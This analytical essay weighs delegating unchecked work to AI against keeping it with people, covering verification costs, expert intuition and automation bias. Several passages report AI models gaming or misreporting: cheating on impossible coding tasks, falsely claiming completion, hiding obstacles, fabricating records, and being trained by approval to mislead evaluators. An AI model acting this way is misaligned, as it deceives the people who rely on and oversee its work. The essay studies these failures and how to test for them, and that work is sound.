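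The time saving is even less certain. In the main calculation, the time per case falls from 172.5 to 116.8 units, about a third. But according to the appendix, the recorded time was longer with the AI than without it. Huang and colleagues attribute some of this to using the interface and subtract an estimate of that time. For every case in which the clinician ended up agreeing with the AI, they subtract the clinician's average time for a whole reading without AI, which seems far too much for entering an answer. If the recorded times are closer to the truth, this clinician was both slower and less accurate with the AI.

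The strict scoring rule makes both readers look worse than they probably were, because a reading with 13 of 14 findings correct counts as a failure, the same as one with none correct. If errors on the 14 findings were independent, success rates of 44.7% and 36.8% would mean getting about 94% and 93% of individual findings right. The rule also treats a missed tumour and a trivial disagreement as equally bad.

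When fitted to these data, the model implies that the clinician should have worked alone. It puts the clinician's stake in a correct reading at 4,646 units of time, so losing five percentage points of accuracy is equivalent to losing about 244 units, compared with the 56 supposedly saved. That estimate of the stake comes from assuming that the clinician chose the best possible amount of checking. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way of mapping data onto the model, not as a test of it, and one clinician and 38 cases would hardly be enough for a test.

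### Delegation with no check at all

The simple rule is about tasks without a check, which in the model means setting φ to zero. Delegated tasks then succeed with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>. Call the difference in value between success and failure the *stake*. It is the benefit of getting the task right plus the loss from getting it wrong. Unchecked delegation pays if

effort saved > stake × (*p*<sub>w</sub> − *p*<sub>a</sub>).

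Delegating a task can be worthwhile even when the agent is less accurate than a person and no check would catch its errors. If an agent is right 65% of the time, a person is right 75% of the time, and an error loses £10, delegating adds £1 to the expected loss. That is worthwhile for anyone who values the effort saved at more than £1. The engineers at Anthropic who delegated throwaway code were in roughly this position. If an error would lose £100,000, the same difference in accuracy adds £10,000 to the expected loss, and most people would keep the task.

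Without a check, there is no second attempt, so the comparison is between the AI's first attempt and the worker's. If the AI is more accurate than the worker, the right-hand side is negative, and delegation is worthwhile even if it saves no effort. Adding a check would still improve the result, but the lack of one is no reason to give the task to the less accurate party, so the model does not by itself reserve unchecked tasks for people.

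The model gives this result because nobody checks the worker either. In the default example, 25% of the results are wrong when the worker does the task by hand, and none of those errors are corrected. The model therefore already includes the main objection to the simple rule. Someone who wants to reserve unchecked tasks for humans has to argue either that people are more accurate at them, which is an empirical question, or that something outside the model matters.

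The model treats every failure as equally harmful, whoever caused it. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person 75%. The AI makes 20 errors per 100 tasks and the person 25, but the AI still does more harm if its average error is more than 1.25 times as harmful as the person's. This could happen if the person's mistakes are mostly slips and the AI's are occasionally bizarre, but the person's errors could also be the more harmful ones.

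People also may not know the success rates, since these tasks often lack ground truth. Huang and colleagues consider a worker who believes the AI is right 70% of the time when it is right 65% of the time. This worker expects to lose only half as much accuracy as they will, and so delegates tasks they should keep. If an external check regularly exposed the AI's errors, the worker would probably notice the mistake. Without one, the worker can go on believing the wrong figure for years. This is a good reason for caution about delegating unchecked tasks, but workers may misjudge their own accuracy for the same reason.

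### When the worker gains and the institution loses

So far the calculation has had only one stake. Huang and colleagues give the worker and the institution different ones. In their default example, the worker's stake is 14 (8 for success and 6 for failure) and the institution's is 26 (14 and 12). The effort of doing the task by hand ranges from 0 to 5 depending on how efficient the worker is, and the institution counts only 30% of that effort as a cost of its own. Using the AI costs nothing. For the least efficient worker, unchecked delegation then has these effects:

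| | Worker | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 14 | 26 |
| Loss from 10 points less accuracy | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Value of effort saved | 5 | 1.5 |
| Net effect | +3.6 | −1.1 |

Any worker who saves more than 1.4 in effort would rather delegate without checking than do the task by hand. The institution loses whenever a worker delegates this way, because even the largest saving is worth only 1.5 to it. The least efficient worker would gain from delegating to any AI that is right more than 39% of the time, while the institution would want the AI to be right at least 69% of the time. Their thresholds differ because the worker bears less of the harm from an error and more of the effort of the work, not because anyone is lazy or mistaken about the AI.

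Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the conflict visible, so they aren't evidence of how common it is. If the institution's stake were also 14, its loss would be 1.4, and it would approve unchecked delegation by the least efficient workers. But it seems realistic that a hospital or a law firm loses more from a serious mistake than the employee who made it, and that the employee cares more than the institution about going home on time.

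The institution could try to make the worker care more about the result, but this has a limited effect. The worker's stake would have to rise from 14 to 50, almost twice the institution's own stake, to deter delegation that saves the worker 5 in effort. The model also does not account for the fact that an employer can reward success and penalise failure only if it finds out which one occurred. When an error stays hidden, the worker may never be penalised for it, so the worker's real stake is probably smallest on the tasks where nothing else would catch the error.

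Paying people to check is more promising. When Huang and colleagues add a small reward for each unit of checking effort, more workers check and the institution loses out less often. This works only if the task has a workable check and the employer can see whether workers carry it out. A log can show that someone opened a report and spent ten minutes on it, but not whether they thought about it.

If a task is reserved for humans, someone needs the time to do it. In another version of the model, workers have limited time or attention. Some who would have preferred to do the task by hand now delegate it without checking, because they don't have enough time or attention for the manual work and aren't good enough at checking to make it worthwhile. An institution that reserves a task without making time for it may get unchecked delegation anyway.

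### Why behaviour can switch suddenly

In the model, a worker can delegate any fraction of the time, but each additional bit of delegation brings the same gain or loss as the one before. The best choice is therefore always to delegate everything or nothing, so a small change in the worker or the AI can switch the worker from one to the other.

Suppose a worker is so bad at checking that it is never worth the effort. If doing the task by hand costs this worker 1.39, they always do it themselves and get 75% right. If it costs 1.41, they always delegate it without checking, and the success rate drops to 65%. The worker is almost indifferent between the two options at that point, but the institution is worse off by about 2.2.

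A worker who gets better at checking may switch from manual work to checked delegation. With the default values and a manual effort of 1, this happens once the worker checks well enough that they would choose to catch about 35% of the errors. Maintaining accuracy would require catching 38%, so the success rate falls from 75% to 74.1%. The worker breaks even because the effort saved makes up for the lost accuracy, but the institution loses a little. It would have been better off if the worker had been slightly worse at checking and had continued to work by hand. If the worker's checking keeps improving, the institution eventually gains.

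A worker usually moves from unchecked to checked delegation gradually, checking a little at first and then more as checking becomes more worthwhile. The switch is sudden if the first bit of checking takes the most effort, as when a programmer has to understand an unfamiliar codebase before being able to find anything wrong with a change to it.

Better AI can trigger the same switches. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, which is still below the worker's 75%. The worker's loss from unchecked delegation falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Poor checkers whose effort of doing the task by hand lies between these two values now delegate it, so their success rate falls from 75% to 70% even though the AI has improved. This can happen only while the AI is less accurate than the worker. During that period, an institution that upgrades its AI should check which tasks its staff stop doing themselves.

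It is unclear how sudden such switches are in practice. Huang and colleagues show that a small penalty for heavy reliance on AI creates a narrow range of partial delegation, and that variation in task difficulty blurs the boundaries further. A gradual rise in an organisation's average AI use is also compatible with the model, because each worker could switch suddenly but at a different time. The three ways of working and the conflict of interest remain after these changes to the model, and they matter more here than how sharp the boundaries are.

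### Four regions of cost

The conflict between worker and institution can reappear between the institution and everyone else. Suppose the institution in the example bears only half of its stake of 26, and its customers bear the rest. Its own loss from unchecked delegation falls to 1.3, which is less than the 1.5 it can save, so it may now want its least efficient workers to delegate without checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is largely about this possibility. Its two conditions for safe automation, a cheap enough agent and affordable verification, divide tasks into four regions:

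| | Verification within budget | Verification over budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Person cheaper than an agent** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the two lower regions, people do the work anyway because agents are too expensive. In the safe industrial zone, the simple rule and market incentives both lead to delegation. The rule makes a difference only in the runaway risk zone, where agents are cheap but checking their work is expensive. Under the rule, people would do this work, but a firm that does not bear the full cost of errors has a strong incentive to use agents. As agents become cheaper, tasks move from the lower row to the upper one. Unverifiable work that people now do simply because agents are expensive would then have to be deliberately reserved for them.

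The paper calculates the cost of verification as

wage × feedback delay / relevant experience.

The delay is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right. Experience reduces the cost of verification because an expert can often foresee a problem without waiting for it. If an expert earns £400 a day and has an experience score of 10, verification costs £400 divided by 10, or £40, for each day of delay. A budget of £2,000 then covers tasks whose errors show up within 50 days. Checking code for a bug that would appear within an hour costs almost nothing. Verifying an investment that takes three years to succeed or fail costs about £44,000, far over the budget.

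Hiring a more experienced expert may not help. If experience doubles and the wage stays the same, the delay that the budget covers doubles to 100 days. But the paper suggests that the wages of the most experienced people may rise faster than their experience. If doubling the experience multiplied the wage by 2.8, the same budget would cover only about 35 days. On this account, experts would still check work where failure is expensive for whoever deploys the agent, for instance because of strict liability or regulation in healthcare and finance. Elsewhere, firms would check only a sample of the work or none of it.

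The formula charges the expert's full wage for three years of waiting, though the review itself might take only an afternoon. The paper justifies this by noting that the expert is responsible for the outcome the whole time. Bearing that risk is a real cost, but there is no particular reason for it to be proportional to a wage. The formula also has no separate term for the effort of reviewing, which was the whole burden in the earlier example of 200 reports a day. And it treats feedback that comes too late to be an external check as only an added expense.

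The paper assumes most of its structure. It takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth in computing power as inputs without estimating them, and the tasks on its map of the four regions are invented. It also treats checking as all or nothing, so any task within budget counts as verified. Huang and colleagues instead let the chance of detection rise with effort.

The simple rule depends most on the assumption, in the paper's equation for productive work, that human hours on measurable tasks count in full whether or not anyone checks them. Agents' work counts only to the extent that people can verify it. In the default example of Huang and colleagues, the unchecked worker is right 75% of the time and the unchecked AI 65%. Applying the paper's assumption there would be like treating the worker as always right and the AI as worth nothing. Under that assumption, unchecked work looks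 dangerous only when agents do it. The paper may be right that agents optimise for whatever people measure and neglect the rest, but people do this too.

The paper takes its evidence from other studies. For example, it notes that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge the result in seconds. This fits the theory, but it fits verifier's law equally well, since AI may also have learned to do these things early. The paper also cites a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI, as a sign that firms are automating the junior work through which people learn to check.

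Gan looked for a related pattern in all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, a US database of occupations, scoring how much each task involves producing something rather than judging it. White-collar occupations with more production work have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022, so the difference can't be mainly due to recent AI. Gan also tested for a decline specific to entry-age workers and found none, but the test didn't measure hiring directly, and the predicted shortage of people experienced at judging work would take years to appear. The task scores agreed well with the average of four human coders, but they are still uncertain because the coders often disagreed with each other.

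Gan also has some data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, on whether checking keeps up with production. The conference has found about four reviewers per paper since 2021 even as submissions have grown, which is some evidence against treating human checking capacity as fixed. However, reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers report less confidence in them, so each paper may be getting a weaker check.

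## Whether people do better than AI when nobody checks

Written out in full, the argument for reserving unchecked tasks for people has four premises:

1. On some tasks, nobody catches errors before they do harm.
2. On those tasks, AI makes more errors than the person who would otherwise do the work, or more harmful ones.
3. The person's skill does not depend on the feedback that is missing.
4. Keeping the task costs less than the errors it avoids.

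Some tasks clearly fit the first premise, and the fourth depends on the stakes and the hours involved. The other two concern how good people and AI are at the work. They shouldn't be taken for granted, even when someone who has done a job for twenty years seems obviously better at it than new software, because if nobody checks the task, perhaps nobody checked that person's past work either.

### Skill without feedback

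In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often make good decisions within seconds without comparing options. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, starting in the Israeli army, where his team watched candidates for officer training do a group exercise and predicted how well each would perform. The officer school's results later showed that the predictions were almost worthless, yet the team felt just as confident about the next group of candidates.

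Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that signs a person can observe dependably predict what happens next, and the person has to have learned those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well, because fire behaves regularly and a wrong guess about it usually shows within minutes. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, so practice does little for them. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet the conditions.

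An unchecked task can still meet the feedback condition, because people can learn from feedback that comes too late to prevent harm. A weather forecaster who fails to predict a frost finds out by morning, too late to save the crops, but will have hundreds more mornings to learn from. So a person can become skilled at a task that has no external check, provided they eventually find out the outcomes, which often they don't. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists, who see the effects of their actions almost at once, with radiologists, who find out little about the diagnoses they get wrong. A radiologist could learn from a tumour that surfaces two years after a normal reading, but only if somebody tells them about it.

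Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and so gave them the disease. Each new case made the physician more confident. One-sided feedback can mislead in a similar way.

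Political analysts work in an irregular environment and get slow feedback. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue. Most experienced analysts probably lack the skill that a government would be trying to protect by reserving this kind of forecasting for them.

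However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and much unchecked work relies on explicit reasoning. A tax adviser applying a new rule has had no feedback on it, but can read it and has learned from older rules how tax law generally works. Radiologists train on scans with confirmed diagnoses before they read scans without them. Both learned on tasks with known answers and apply the skill to tasks without them. This is a reasonable defence of the third premise, but an AI trained on checkable tasks is in much the same position, so anyone who trusts the radiologist for this reason should at least ask whether the AI's skill carries over too.

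People have a clearer advantage when the answer depends on something that only they know. A couple choosing a name for their child need no feedback to know which names they like, and a manager may know that two colleagues can't work together even though nobody has written it down. People could give the agent this information, but they often don't think of everything it would need.

### Comparisons where somebody knows the answer

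Testing the second premise directly requires correct answers to compare against, which many unchecked tasks lack. Researchers can record the people's and the AI's answers and wait until the correct ones are known, as in a forecasting contest, or they can use cases whose answers they already know and hide those answers from the participants. Neither method works for a choice like the publisher's between two novels.

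Psychologists were making such comparisons long before AI agents existed. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared professionals' judgements with a formula's predictions about human health and behaviour, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By one way of counting, the formula did substantially better in 64 studies, the professionals in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The professionals' experience made no consistent difference. They did worse relative to the formulas when the information included a clinical interview.

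This is strong evidence against assuming that a person is the safer choice. Even the 64 ties count against reserving the task for people, because a professional usually costs much more than a formula, and equal accuracy doesn't justify the extra cost.

Still, most such formulas are fitted to past cases with known outcomes, so they show what a machine can do when somebody has collected the answers, even if nobody checks each new prediction. Lewis Goldberg (1970) found that a formula can have an advantage even without those answers. He built formulas that imitated how 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients, and most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, while a tired or distracted clinician may judge them differently on different days.

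An AI agent doesn't necessarily have this advantage, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and may not have been fitted to the task at all. Grove and colleagues' results therefore weaken the case for people more than they strengthen the case for agents.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described a well-known exception in the 1950s. A formula might correctly predict from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the person broke a leg on Thursday should overrule it. People can notice a rare, decisive fact that the formula's designers never included. But they also tend to think they have found such a fact when they haven't, which is one reason that letting professionals overrule a formula whenever they like often makes the results worse. Agents complicate the example, since an agent that reads the person's messages might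 learn about the broken leg before a clinician does.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Even when nobody formally checks a task, colleagues sometimes notice mistakes by chance, so the comparison depends on how many mistakes they miss as well as how many are made. Suppose a person gets 25% of such tasks wrong and colleagues notice half of the mistakes in time. Then 12.5% of the tasks end in an error that nobody catches in time. If an AI gets only 20% wrong but colleagues notice just 30% of its mistakes in time, the figure is 14%, so the AI does more harm despite being more accurate.

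In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give five reasons to expect something like this. Their subject is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but most of their reasons would apply to other work that is hard to judge. They set aside the possibility that the AI is deliberately sabotaging the research.

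The best-supported reason is that developers train models partly on human approval. This teaches a model to do good work if the people rating its answers can reliably recognise it. But if their judgement is systematically flawed, the training rewards whatever looks right to them, and the errors that remain are the ones they tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue this without testing it, but Wen and colleagues (2024) ran a relevant experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to earn human approval and then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The training made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming problems, but did not make the models more accurate. People also learn to please whoever evaluates them, though probably less intensively.

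This makes some of the evidence in AI's favour hard to interpret. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. The editors didn't know which were which, and they preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases. The AI's reviews may really have been better, and experienced editors are much better judges than hurried volunteers. But the editors' preferences don't prove the reviews were better, and we would expect a model trained for approval to do well on this kind of test.

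Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make unfamiliar kinds of mistake. An agent asked to test whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals might put the test in a file called "scheming\_test.py", which would reveal the test to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues support this argument with an example but don't measure what reviewers miss. A bizarre mistake may also be easier to notice than an ordinary one.

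AI systems' errors are also likely to be more correlated than people's, because the systems share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods. Researchers have measured such correlations between models on test questions, but there is much less evidence about long pieces of research. Correlation need not increase the average number of errors. If each of twenty analysts has a 5% chance of misreading a contract clause, on average one will misread it, and the other nineteen can point out the mistake. If twenty copies of one model have the same 5% chance but always read the clause the same way, the average is still one misreading, but there is a 5% chance that all twenty will misread it and none will disagree.

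An agent with half a person's error rate still makes five times as many errors if it writes ten times as many reports, and the people reviewing them may start to hurry. To support the claim about hurried reviewers, Bowkis and colleagues cite earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. But a fair comparison would also include whatever the additional reports are worth, and an institution could avoid the problem by asking for fewer of them.

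Finally, future AI systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow, in which case a reviewer couldn't find the flaw however long they looked. This is still a prediction, but AI systems can already leave reviewers with no reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the model GPT-6 Astra had solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working.

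Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Testers could measure this because they could tell that the tasks were impossible, so the figures reveal little about errors that testers can't recognise. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a study in which unaided reviewers caught only 36.7% of AI errors. But that study doesn't show that AI errors are *harder* to catch than human ones. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same reviewers work by people and by AI on the same tasks, with known errors in both, and compare how many they missed.

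### Whether a good record carries over

People who want to delegate an unchecked task can't cite the agent's record on that task, so they are likely to cite its record on others. On checkable tasks, that record is now very good. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

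There are good reasons to expect some of this ability to carry over. Planning, reading carefully and noticing contradictions are useful in almost any task, whether or not anyone can score it. Models are also good at writing, which has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing quite reliably, even if they can't say exactly what makes it good, so developers had a useful training signal for it. Success at writing therefore isn't much evidence about work that people systematically misjudge. They also point out that developers can't directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task if they can't evaluate the results.

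The best available evidence comes from intermediate cases, where there is no answer key but experts can assess the result. METR asked models to design new tests of AI abilities and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, so the result doesn't show that models can't do this at all. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

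METR has seen a similar weakness in individual models. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's evaluations, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) concluded that the later Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks" but probably still couldn't fully automate AI research.

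Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared models with people more directly by giving the models its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An analyst who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

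*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in Epoch's November results, none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Yet these two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index would have given almost no warning of the 17-point difference. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have them judge their own work.

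These results support the second premise for some current research work, but they may make AI look slightly worse than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If they remove each task once AI can do it, only tasks AI can't yet do will remain. Epoch's standard also reflects its own preferences, such as what a clear chart looks like, and a longtime employee knows these better than a model that has just seen some examples.

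The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work also appears inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete there with an 80% success rate to the length predicted from their benchmark scores. The predictions were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. Some of the difference may come from messy instructions or missing background, which would also make the work harder for a new human employee. The predictions are also extrapolated from other scores, which may explain part of the error. But a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that an agent will succeed as often at work as it does on benchmarks.

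Honesty may carry over even less well than skill, because a record of completed tasks includes few cases where the honest answer was "I couldn't do it". In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced the omissions. According to Neely (2026), in *Give your agent a job it cannot finish*, OpenAI reported in December that its audits had found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

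Neely recommends a simple test for this. The tester deletes one receipt from the set that goes with an expense sheet, then asks the agent to match every line to a receipt and report exactly what is missing. The agent passes if it names the missing receipt and doesn't alter the records. Because the tester knows what is missing, the test can catch a kind of error that might otherwise go unnoticed. A few trials reveal little, though. An agent that invents a receipt one time in ten would pass a single trial 90% of the time, ten independent trials in a row 35% of the time, and thirty 4% of the time. Models that detect signs of a test may also behave differently outside it.

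The comparison so far assumes that the person works alone, but a person who keeps a task may still ask an AI agent for advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly chose which option an agent would favour. Professional analysts working with the agent chose that option 86% of the time. If that is typical, an agent's errors can still largely determine the result of a task reserved for a person.

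## Whether human approval can replace a missing check

The analysts who chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time had kept the decision for themselves, at least on paper. Companies and regulators often call this kind of arrangement a "human in the loop", and they offer it as the safeguard for work that nothing else would check. The phrase covers at least three roles:

1. *Doing the task.* A radiologist reads a scan without AI and writes the report.
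2. *Deciding with advice.* The radiologist reads the scan with an AI's suggestion on the screen and writes the report.
3. *Approving finished work.* The AI writes the report, and the radiologist signs it or sends it back.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields where the person had different jobs. In aviation the job was to prevent accidents, in autonomous weapons to authorise an attack, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. Someone using an AI agent may now have all of these jobs at once, while also trying to get their own work done.

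Approval could be an external check, because the approver is at least separate from whoever did the work. A person who does the task does not provide such a check, because any errors would be their own. Much the same is true of someone who decides with an AI's advice, since they and the AI produce the answer together.

Human approval easily meets two of the four conditions for a check. It comes before the work goes out, and an approver with the authority to refuse can act on what they find. But its outcome may not depend on whether the error is present, and it may not be independent of the agent. Suppose an agent summarises a 60-page contract and a lawyer approves the summary without opening the contract. The lawyer might notice a contradiction, or a date they know to be wrong. But if the summary leaves out a penalty clause, the lawyer will approve it just as readily as if the contract had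 no such clause, so the approval does not check for that error.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In most of the relevant experiments, researchers give people advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and see how it affects their answers. In a well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

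| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Implied accuracy on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column weights the other two by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. On these figures, only the very experienced radiologists beat that, and only by about a point. They departed from some suggestions, correctly rating five or six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions but getting about five of the other 28 wrong.

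Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that nobody's treatment depended on the ratings, and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. A lower error rate would reduce the harm from wrong suggestions, but it wouldn't necessarily make human review more worthwhile, because reviewers would have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers they could wrongly change.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave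 the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the difference came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger.

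The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that wrong advice is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than the baseline.

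People can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI did not flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

AI support can still be worth having overall. Suppose an AI flags 800 of 1,000 cancers, and its flags raise the readers' detection of those 800 from 80% to 92%. The readers then find 96 more of those cancers. If their detection of the other 200 falls from 71% to 39%, they miss 64 more of those. They still find 32 more cancers in total, but they have become a much weaker check on the AI's misses. Their errors have become more correlated with the AI's, in the sense used earlier for two AI checkers.

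Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A manager's approval may therefore be a weak check on a colleague's finished work, as well as on an AI's.

### Training a model on approval

Training a model to earn human approval can also change the work it produces. The main evidence for this danger has been an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which such training made people accept more wrong answers. That evidence now looks weaker, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the training had given the model little chance to answer correctly.

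In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. A second model, standing in for human judges, scored the argument without seeing the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to be correct.

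Chandna and colleagues gave both models enough of the story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

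The researchers who repeated the experiment tested only one version of it and left out the part with human judges. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the size of the original effect is no longer a good guide to what ordinary training does. Their result does fit the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that training on human feedback goes wrong when the judges can't tell which answers are right.

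### Loss of skill

A person who relies on AI may also get worse at the work they are supposed to judge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025; summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

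The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou's main worry is that the patients examined before and after AI was introduced may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. It isn't clear how patients came to be examined without AI once it was in use, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that difference should have raised detection. The average number of *advanced* adenomas found per examination barely changed, which suggests that most of the additional misses were less dangerous growths.

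Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that gain disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase.

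This does not strongly contradict the Polish result. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Those doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) fits this explanation less well. Okumura and colleagues followed a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so that aided and unaided examinations went on side by side for three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among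 the doctors who were already good at it.

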